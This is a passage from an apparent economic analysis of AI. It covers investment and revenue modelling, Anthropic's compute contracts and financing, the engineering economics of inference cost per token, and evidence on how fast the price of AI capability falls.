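The new stock is then about $1,667 billion, 2.7 times the old one. In the model, the most profitable amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen 2.7-fold. Nobody knows what the required rate of return should be, but it cancels out of this calculation.

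The AI sector's output would then rise from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion a year by the end of 2027. In the model, a third of output goes to the owners of equipment, so they would receive about $490 billion of the increase. This is close to the $480 billion from the simpler calculation, but both calculations use the same spending figures, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

The paper then allows for more booms of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030. Depending on how many occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest uncertainty; they did not estimate it from data.

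The 2.7 figure measures only what managers seem to believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, like the investment in fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, and that companies in a race may each build as if they were going to win. To allow for this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the sole survivor. The required increase ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every case requires a large boom. They also note that cautious managers may be investing too little, in which case the true boom is bigger.

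Another weakness is that 44 per cent of the $2,452 billion is the paper's own estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the same formula would give 2.4 instead of 2.7. Managers would still be counting on a very large increase. But their willingness to spend is not evidence that customers will pay, and customer payment is the part of the loop in doubt.

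### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead a developer has to commit. Published totals range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because the totals have different dates and cover different contracts.

| Published in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | Six partners, from a confidential draft |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for more Google chips |
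| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts |
| Late October | about $800 billion | Computing of all kinds |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. It includes $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip designer AMD. By late October, the public prospectus had figures for Google, Microsoft and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) that were $53 billion higher in total. The remaining difference from Tully's $630 billion, about $59 billion, presumably comes from a seventh contract or larger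 leases.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this amount out of its own total because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Rijo noted that the first public filing left the overall total blank. Mowshowitz therefore presumably added separate entries to reach a figure of roughly $800 billion. The November totals are the most complete because they include leases and smaller contracts that the earlier lists omitted, as well as deals that Anthropic signed after September.

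Anthropic owes most of this money even if it leaves the capacity unused. That was true of about 80 per cent of the $518 billion and 70 per cent of the $630 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came under agreements that one side could end or that still depended on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or premises. The other $682 billion or so, about 76 per cent, did not. In the first year that share rises to about 94 per cent, because only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due comes under those agreements.

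*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic must pay: $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity.

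The SpaceX contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either company can leave with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Anthropic can therefore drop the capacity if demand is lower than expected, but SpaceX can take it back if it finds a better use.

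### What happens if sales stop growing

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest payment schedule. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest by 2045. Payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58 per cent of revenue during that period, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year, three times its annualised third-quarter sales.

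Anthropic has plenty of money for the near future. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its November share offering raised another $81.3 billion. If sales stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, and costs other than compute (excluding donation charges) stayed at about $23 billion a year, Anthropic would use up about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each later year. Its money would then last until roughly the spring of 2030, or longer if it left the SpaceX contracts.

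This makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but several years of weak growth would still be dangerous. Dario Amodei says Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to its rivals, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since then, after a year of growth well above its own expectations, so that scenario has probably changed. Kahn's point that Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice matters more for computing contracts that run for ten or twenty years.

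### Borrowing against the developer's promise

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Other companies buy the chips and build the buildings, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so someone must find a use for that power after the first chips are obsolete.

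In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up one of these arrangements to finance AI equipment, starting with $35 billion, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, described about $31 billion of senior loans and $4.5 billion of junior loans, whose lenders are repaid after the senior lenders and so take the first losses if the rent falls short.

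Broadcom was also to support the senior loans if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected at the end of the lease. This makes the loans safer for an insurance company or pension fund, which lowers the interest rate. But it leaves a chip supplier exposed to a fall in the value of its own chips, which is most likely when demand for new ones is also weak.

The hyperscalers are also relying more on outside money. Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026, and Radar Digital reported in October that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by selling shares. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Borrowing lets companies add computing capacity faster than revenue allows, but they must make payments on fixed dates, whether or not the models are selling. If lenders become nervous, capacity can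 shrink even for a developer with plenty of cash, because its suppliers can no longer afford to build.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Critics say that when suppliers invest in their own customers, demand looks larger than it is, because part of the investment comes back to the supplier as sales.

Anthropic has several arrangements that could work this way:

| Supplier | Shares bought under 2026 agreements | Further financing available | Anthropic's commitment to it |
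|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | up to $20 billion | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5 billion | up to $15 billion | at least $110 billion |
| Broadcom | – | up to $42 billion | about $161 billion |
| AMD | – | up to $5 billion | over $20 billion |

The Broadcom arrangement is the most circular, because Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers it credit to pay the rent. Amazon's further financing comes in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, so the money is tied to buying more from Amazon. Google's financing depends partly on revenue targets, which makes it a better sign of outside demand.

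Even if Anthropic drew every dollar, these suppliers would provide about $97 billion, a little less than a quarter of what it has promised them. The rest would have to come from customers and other investors. The critics' claim is weaker still for the computing Anthropic has already bought, because its customers paid it more than its whole compute bill in the first nine months of 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both suppliers and customers, but no single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue.

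The claim fits OpenAI in 2025 much better. Its revenue covered only 38 per cent of its costs, so investors paid for most of what it bought. OpenAI bought much of this from Microsoft, which owned part of the company, so Microsoft's sales to OpenAI that year were a poor measure of demand from outside customers, even though the computers did real work.

There is more reason to doubt future orders than past sales. Amazon's cloud business reported about $578 billion of contracted future sales at the end of September, and by Sean's calculation Anthropic's minimum commitment accounts for 19 per cent of it. Amazon has a legal right to that money but will receive it only if Anthropic keeps finding customers or investors. If Anthropic cannot pay, Amazon loses both the sales and much of the value of its Anthropic shares. Telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent were in a similar position around 2000,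 because they had lent customers the money to buy their products and many of those customers failed.

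## What determines the cost of producing a token

AI developers pay for computing by the hour and mostly sell it by the token. The cost of producing a token is therefore the chip time it takes multiplied by the price of that time. Chip time per token depends heavily on how many customers the model serves at once. The same model on the same chip can cost almost 300 times as much per token when it serves one customer as when it serves a few hundred.

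### Reading the input and writing the answer

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip stores them in its high-bandwidth memory and must fetch them each time it uses them. For each token, an ordinary model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations.

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. They are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and apply it to every token. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again at every step.

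A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 140 gigabytes. At its full rated speed, an Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second and fetches 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. If one H100 could hold the whole model, fetching the parameters would take 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a 1,000-token letter would take 142 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes. The arithmetic for one token of the reply would take only 0.14 milliseconds, but fetching the parameters would still take 42, so a chip serving just one customer would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time during decode.

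Chip designers have found it easier to speed up arithmetic than memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that arithmetic on Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit calculations, which language models hardly use, so it is only a rough guide to the gap for these models. A review of chip designs, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), also concludes that memory is the main constraint.

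Prices reflect the difference between the stages. Developers have typically charged three to five times as much for an output token as for an input token, according to the chip designer Reiner Pope in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Erdil's model and the best batch size

Operators avoid most of the waste in decode by serving many requests together, in a batch. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it to compute the next token for every customer in the batch. Erdil models the cost with two quantities. For a model that fits on one chip and has short inputs, the chip-seconds needed per token are the larger of

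pN / (bB) and 2N / C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C the arithmetic speed in operations per second. The left-hand expression is the time spent fetching parameters, shared among b requests. The right-hand one is the time spent on arithmetic, which each request needs for itself. The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts.

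A larger batch lowers the cost until the two times are equal. Setting pN / (bB) equal to 2N / C and solving for b gives the best batch size:

b* = pC / (2B)

The model's size, N, cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the number format. For the H100 it is 2 × 989 trillion / (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295. At that batch size, each token takes 0.142 milliseconds of chip time, so a million tokens take 142 seconds. At $2 an hour for the chip, that costs about 8 cents.

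| Requests served together | Time per step | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 24 | $23.22 |
| 10 | 42 ms | 24 | $2.32 |
| 100 | 42 ms | 24 | $0.23 |
| 295 | 42 ms | 24 | $0.08 |
| 1,000 | 142 ms | 7 | $0.08 |

Up to 295 requests, another customer adds almost nothing to the operator's costs and slows nobody down. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stays the same, so the operator is better off starting a second copy of the model on another chip.

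Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the ratio behind b* has stayed at around 300 over several generations of Nvidia chips. Storing the parameters in 8-bit form halves the time needed to fetch them, and the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the ratio stays the same and the cost halves.

Pope compares a batch to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one waits 20 milliseconds for the next, which a customer would not notice. But an operator with few customers runs nearly empty batches, which cost almost as much as full ones.

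### Why extra chips eventually stop helping

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 140-gigabyte model needs at least two, and usually more to leave room for the customers' inputs. The operator splits every layer of the model among the chips, and each chip fetches and calculates only its own share. If the chips could exchange results instantly, eight of them would produce each token eight times as fast as one, at the same cost, because each would be in use for an eighth of the time.

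In practice the exchanges take time. Llama 3 70B, a model of this size from Meta, has 80 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, or 320 for every token. Even a tiny message takes some microseconds to arrive, and an exchange among more chips involves more steps. In a simplified version of his model, each exchange among n chips takes 2 × (√n − 1) microseconds. The time per token is then

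0.64 ms × (√n − 1) + 42 ms / n

as long as the batch is no larger than 295. Adding chips shortens the fetching time but lengthens the network delay:

| Chips | Fetching parameters | Network delay | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 | $0.10 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 | $0.21 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | $1.16 |

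The fastest arrangement has about 26 chips. With 100, the answers arrive more slowly and cost more than five times as much.

Doubling memory bandwidth makes answers only about 26 per cent faster in this version of the model, because the top speed grows roughly with the cube root of bandwidth. Erdil found support for this in the chips of the start-up Groq, which had about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth but answered only two to three times as fast. The model predicts about 2.9 times, the cube root of 24. So memory bandwidth mostly determines how cheaply an operator can serve a model at moderate speed, while network delay limits how fast the answers can get. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that designers of inference systems should care more about a network's delay than about how much data it can carry.

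### What customers pay for speed

The table above understates the cost of speed because it assumes that the operator can keep 295 requests in the batch at any speed. A larger batch also means larger messages between the chips, so an operator that wants to answer quickly has to serve fewer people at once, and each of them bears more of the cost.

Generating tokens faster for each user raises the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* reports that H100s served about 95 requests at once at 54 tokens a second each, for $0.59 per million tokens of input and output. At 100 tokens a second each, they could serve only about 16 requests at once, and the cost was 3.7 times as high, at $2.18. Hardware also limits how fast a model can run. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that Nvidia's GB200 system could not serve the same model at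 300 tokens a second.

Several coding tools sell a "fast mode" that is 2.5 times as fast for about six times the usual price. Patel asked whether a "slow mode" could offer a similarly large discount. Pope thought it would save little, because once the batch is large enough, nearly all the remaining cost comes from work that the chips must do separately for each request. Operators could still save money by running jobs for patient customers when demand is low.

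Operators can also get more than one token from each pass through the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in parallel, as it does with an input. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. Erdil estimates that if it accepts 80 per cent of the drafted tokens, the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, and raises the cost per token by about 12 per cent.

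### From 8 cents to a realistic cost

The 8 cents is a lower bound that no operator reaches. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 70 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed, which alone raises the bound to 11 cents. His full model also includes limited network capacity and the time needed to start each operation. To choose a speed, he assumes that a token delivered twice as fast is worth eight times as much to customers. The best arrangement for the 70-billion-parameter model is then eight H100s serving 127 requests at 69 tokens a second each, which costs 52 cents per million tokens.

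The 52-cent cost still depends on always having enough requests to fill the batch. If the chips are idle half the time, the cost doubles to $1.04, 13 times the lower bound. The inference company Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B in 2024, at about 150 tokens a second. Erdil calculates that nobody could have offered that speed at that price with the plain method, even with 8-bit parameters, so Fireworks was probably using speculative decoding or something similar.

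### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 37 billion parameters that each token uses. On an H100 at 16-bit precision, the lower bound on cost for DeepSeek-V3 is about 4 cents per million tokens, half that of the 70-billion-parameter model, although DeepSeek-V3 is ten times as large. But the chips have to hold all 700 billion parameters, and in a large batch they also have to fetch nearly all of them, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a single request needs 3 per cent of the experts, 32 requests need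 about 64 per cent, and 100 need about 96 per cent.

The best batch size is therefore larger, by the ratio of all parameters to those in use:

b* = pC / (2B) × (all parameters / parameters used per token)

For DeepSeek-V3 this is 295 × 19, or about 5,600 requests. Pope gives about 2,400, but he assumes the model uses an eighth of its experts for each token, which does not fit the parameter counts he quotes. With a new batch every 20 milliseconds, 5,600 requests produce 280,000 tokens a second, or 24 billion a day. A small company would struggle to find enough customers for that, but Google would find them easily. Pope recalls announcements that its Gemini models handle hundreds of millions of tokens a second. Mixtures of experts therefore make tokens cheaper mainly for operators with a lot of traffic.

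Developers can't add experts indefinitely. In an older study that Pope discusses, a model with 64 experts that used 370 million parameters per token was about as good as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. It needed less than a third of the arithmetic but far more memory. Network speed is another limit. Operators usually put different experts on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other. That works well within one rack, a cabinet that holds 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 system, but connections between racks are typically about eight times slower. Pope argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the size of these fast-connected groups limits how many parameters a model can have in total.

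### Long inputs and stored context

As a model processes a token, it saves some intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache. When it generates a new token, it reads the saved results for all earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token of input and output.

Customers in a batch share the parameters, but each has a separate stored context. If a model stores k bytes per token of context and the context is L tokens long, the chip-seconds per token become the larger of

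(p × all parameters / b + kL) / B and 2 × parameters used per token / C

A larger batch reduces the parameter term but leaves kL unchanged. With long inputs, fetching the stored context can therefore take most of the time, no matter how many customers the operator has.

Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, an ordinary model with 123 billion parameters from the French developer Mistral. The model stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context, so a context of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up 36 gigabytes. The chips have to read all 36 gigabytes to generate each new token, which costs about $6 per million tokens on H100s at $2 an hour. The arithmetic on the parameters would cost about 14 cents per million tokens.

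Long contexts also limit the batch size because they take up memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, and the parameters of Mistral Large 2 occupy about 245, which leaves room for only ten contexts of 36 gigabytes each. With ten requests in a batch, each also incurs a tenth of the cost of fetching the parameters, which raises the total to about $10 per million tokens.

Developers have responded by reducing k. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the context, about 60 kilobytes per token, but does more arithmetic as a result. This cuts the cost of fetching the context to about $1 per million tokens at the same context length. Other models read only part of the context for each new token, which saves more but can make the answers worse if they skip something important.

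Much longer contexts would still be hard to afford. Patel suggests that an AI worker might need a context of 100 million tokens to remember everything from a month on the job. At 60 kilobytes per token, that is 6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 75 H100s. Fetching it would cost about $1,000 per million tokens written. An agent that works for months will probably have to keep notes and look things up, unless developers find a far more compact way to store context.

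### Reusing what the model has already read

An agent calls the model many times during a job, and each call normally includes the whole history so far. Suppose it makes 100 calls and the history grows by 1,000 tokens each time. If the operator discards the stored context after every call, the model processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, or about 5 million in total. If the operator keeps the stored context, the model processes only the 100,000 new tokens.

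Developers pass on much of this saving to customers. In one price list that Patel and Pope discuss, input normally costs $5 per million tokens. Storing the context for five minutes raises that to $6.25, and reusing it costs about a tenth of the normal price. The input for the agent's job would cost about $25 without reuse and about $3 with it.

Reusing a context costs money because it has to be stored between uses. The 36-gigabyte context of Mistral Large 2 fills 45 per cent of an H100's memory, so keeping it there costs 90 cents an hour even if nobody uses it. Rebuilding it from the original text takes at least 25 seconds of chip time, or 1.4 cents. If an agent pauses for more than a few minutes, perhaps to wait for a person's reply, it is cheaper to delete the context and rebuild it.

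It can be cheaper still to move the context to a slower kind of memory. Pope's rule of thumb is to choose one that takes about as long to read in full as the context will be stored before it is reused. A full read takes about 20 milliseconds for high-bandwidth memory, a few seconds for a server's ordinary memory, about a minute for flash drives and about an hour for hard disks. Since developers offer to save context for either five minutes or an hour, he guesses that they use flash drives and hard disks. The chips must still load the context back into high-bandwidth memory before the model can continue, and then read it again for every token the model writes. Reuse therefore makes an agent's input much cheaper but does not lower the cost of its output.

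### What an hour of chip time costs

The cost per token is proportional to the hourly cost of the chip. Epoch AI has modelled that cost for a typical American data centre owned by a hyperscaler and filled with GB200 systems. A data centre of this kind with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial investment at $38 billion and running costs at $0.9 billion a year, and attributes 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership to the servers.

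To turn the investment into a yearly cost, Epoch AI charges 24 per cent of the price of servers and networking each year, and 13 per cent of the price of the building. These rates fit a return of about 9.5 per cent a year, equipment that lasts five and a half years and a building that lasts 15. On that basis, the cost divides approximately as follows:

| Item | Cost per year | Cost per chip-hour | Share |
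|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $3.9 billion | $0.89 | 45% |
| Networking | $0.5 billion | $0.12 | 6% |
| Building, cooling and electrical systems | $0.9 billion | $0.21 | 11% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.14 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other running costs | $0.3 billion | $0.07 | 4% |
| Financing | $2.3 billion | $0.53 | 27% |
| Total | $8.5 billion | about $1.97 | 100% |

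The servers' share is 45 per cent here instead of 60 because financing has its own row. The hourly figures assume about 490,000 chips, the number the server budget would buy at $3.1 million for a rack of 72. That price comes from *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), which puts the full cost of a rack at $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. Its prices suggest that networking and storage cost nearly twice as much as the table allows for networking. The hourly total is close to the $1.84 per chip-hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for the GB200, but the two estimates are not independent because Epoch AI's server prices also come from SemiAnalysis.

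Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a chip-hour by only about 7 per cent, while halving the price of servers would lower it by 30 per cent, since there would also be less to finance. The price of a server includes Nvidia's profit, so it could fall without any improvement in the technology. Epoch AI also calculates that the yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

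These are costs for a company that owns its chips. A developer that rents them also pays for the owner's profit and the risk that the chips will later sit idle. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 cost a hyperscaler that owned it $1.17 an hour. At that rate, the lower bound for the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 8 cents to less than 5 cents.

A chip that costs more per hour can still produce cheaper tokens. Nvidia's newer Rubin system costs its owner $3.57 per chip-hour, nearly twice as much as the GB200, but in early tests it produced tokens more cheaply at every speed that Ibarra and colleagues compared.

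## Why the price of a given capability falls

Cheaper tokens make AI work cheaper only if a model does not need more of them for each job. People who discuss AI prices often mix up four quantities:

- the price per token
- the price of a fixed test score, meaning the least anyone has to pay for answers of that quality
- the price of completing a task with the best model available
- a customer's total bill

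The price per token and the price of a given capability can fall while the cost per task and total spending rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm uses the best available model to review 1,000 contracts a month. The model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 100,000 tokens per contract, so each review costs $1. A year later, a better model costs $5 per million tokens, but it reasons for much longer and needs a million tokens per contract. Meanwhile, a small model does the same work as last year's best for $1 per million tokens. The firm chooses the better model and gives it twice as many contracts because its reviews are more reliable.

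| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, best model | $10 | $5 |
| Cheapest review of first-year quality | $1 | $0.10 |
| Review by the best model | $1 | $5 |
| Monthly bill | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The firm could have kept the old quality and paid $100 a month.

Real prices show the same split. *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), found that the price of a given score on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models on those benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Some bills have also risen. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding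 as soaring.

### How fast prices have fallen

Among the main recent estimates, Epoch AI's shows the fastest fall in price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

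In their main example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it. Because the decline slows over time, the average of 13-fold a year depends partly on how many recently reached scores the researchers include.

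Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The SWE-bench estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. When the researchers included every model, the annual declines were slower, at 3.8-, 7.0- and 1.6-fold respectively.

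*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports much slower declines because it follows token prices within three price brackets. Prices halved every 1.1 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) among economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years (1.6-fold per year) among mid-tier models, which cost up to $5. Flagship models, above $5, showed almost no trend. But sorting models by price hides much of the decline, since a model that becomes cheap enough drops into a lower bracket. The paper's own illustration of mid-tier prices starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30, well inside the flagship bracket, and ends with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 at $2, a 15-fold fall in about two years.

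The paper attributes the flagship prices to a premium for reasoning models, whose tokens cost on average 31.5 times as much as those of other models, but the ratio varied widely. Reasoning tokens cost 83 times as much in the third quarter of 2024 and 19 times as much in the fourth. In early 2025, when DeepSeek entered the market, they cost only half as much as other tokens, and a quarter later they cost 23 times as much. The 83-fold figure compares a $15 model with an 18-cent one, so it partly measures the gap between flagship and budget models. The price difference for a whole answer would be larger still, because reasoning models also write more tokens.

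*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market for text and code models, much as statisticians do for computers. It combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from dozens of benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or only 1.7-fold a year. Existing models became just 7 per cent cheaper a year. The decline came from new models that did better work at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

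### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold arises because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the best bargain. Customers seem to look for bargains. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold in a year if all models were weighted equally, and more than 20-fold if heavily used models were given more weight.

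Studies of token prices also miss changes in how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, and the cost fell by about two-thirds. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, so token prices alone would suggest that the capability had become more expensive.

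The measured fall in price depends as much on the score chosen as on the test. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found rates from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading if the questions leak into the training data, because a small, cheap model may then score well without being very capable. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with leaks. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it cut the estimated annual price decline from 59 to 32 per cent.

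The estimates of the cheapest route are the most relevant to how soon an existing capability will become affordable. They suggest that its price falls about 5- to 13-fold a year, but they are based on test questions and puzzles. Evidence on the price of completed work is much weaker. Zhu tried to estimate that price but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the only available counts of tokens per task came from the summer of 2026.

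### Where the savings come from

Newer hardware does more computing per dollar. Better software for running models, using techniques such as speculative decoding and compressing stored context, produces more tokens on the same chip. Developers can also build smaller models that match the large models of a year or two earlier, often by training them on a larger model's answers (distillation). According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Sellers also accept thinner margins when rivals catch up.

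Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to cost, so the researchers attributed the price decline among these models to technical progress and took any faster decline among closed models as a sign of thinner margins. They then divided the open-weight decline by an estimate of how much cheaper hardware became. The remaining decline, about threefold a year, combines the effects of smaller models and better software for running them.

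| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better software and smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes, multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The effects of the different causes multiply together, so their shares of the price fall are calculated with logarithms. Hardware's share is 21 per cent on GPQA Diamond (ln 1.43 / ln 5.3) and 15 per cent on AIME. These shares may be slightly too high. The study assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, but Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, whom it cites, says that performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent, which lowers the cost by only 23 per cent. Using 23 per cent reduces hardware's share to 16 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 11 per cent on AIME.

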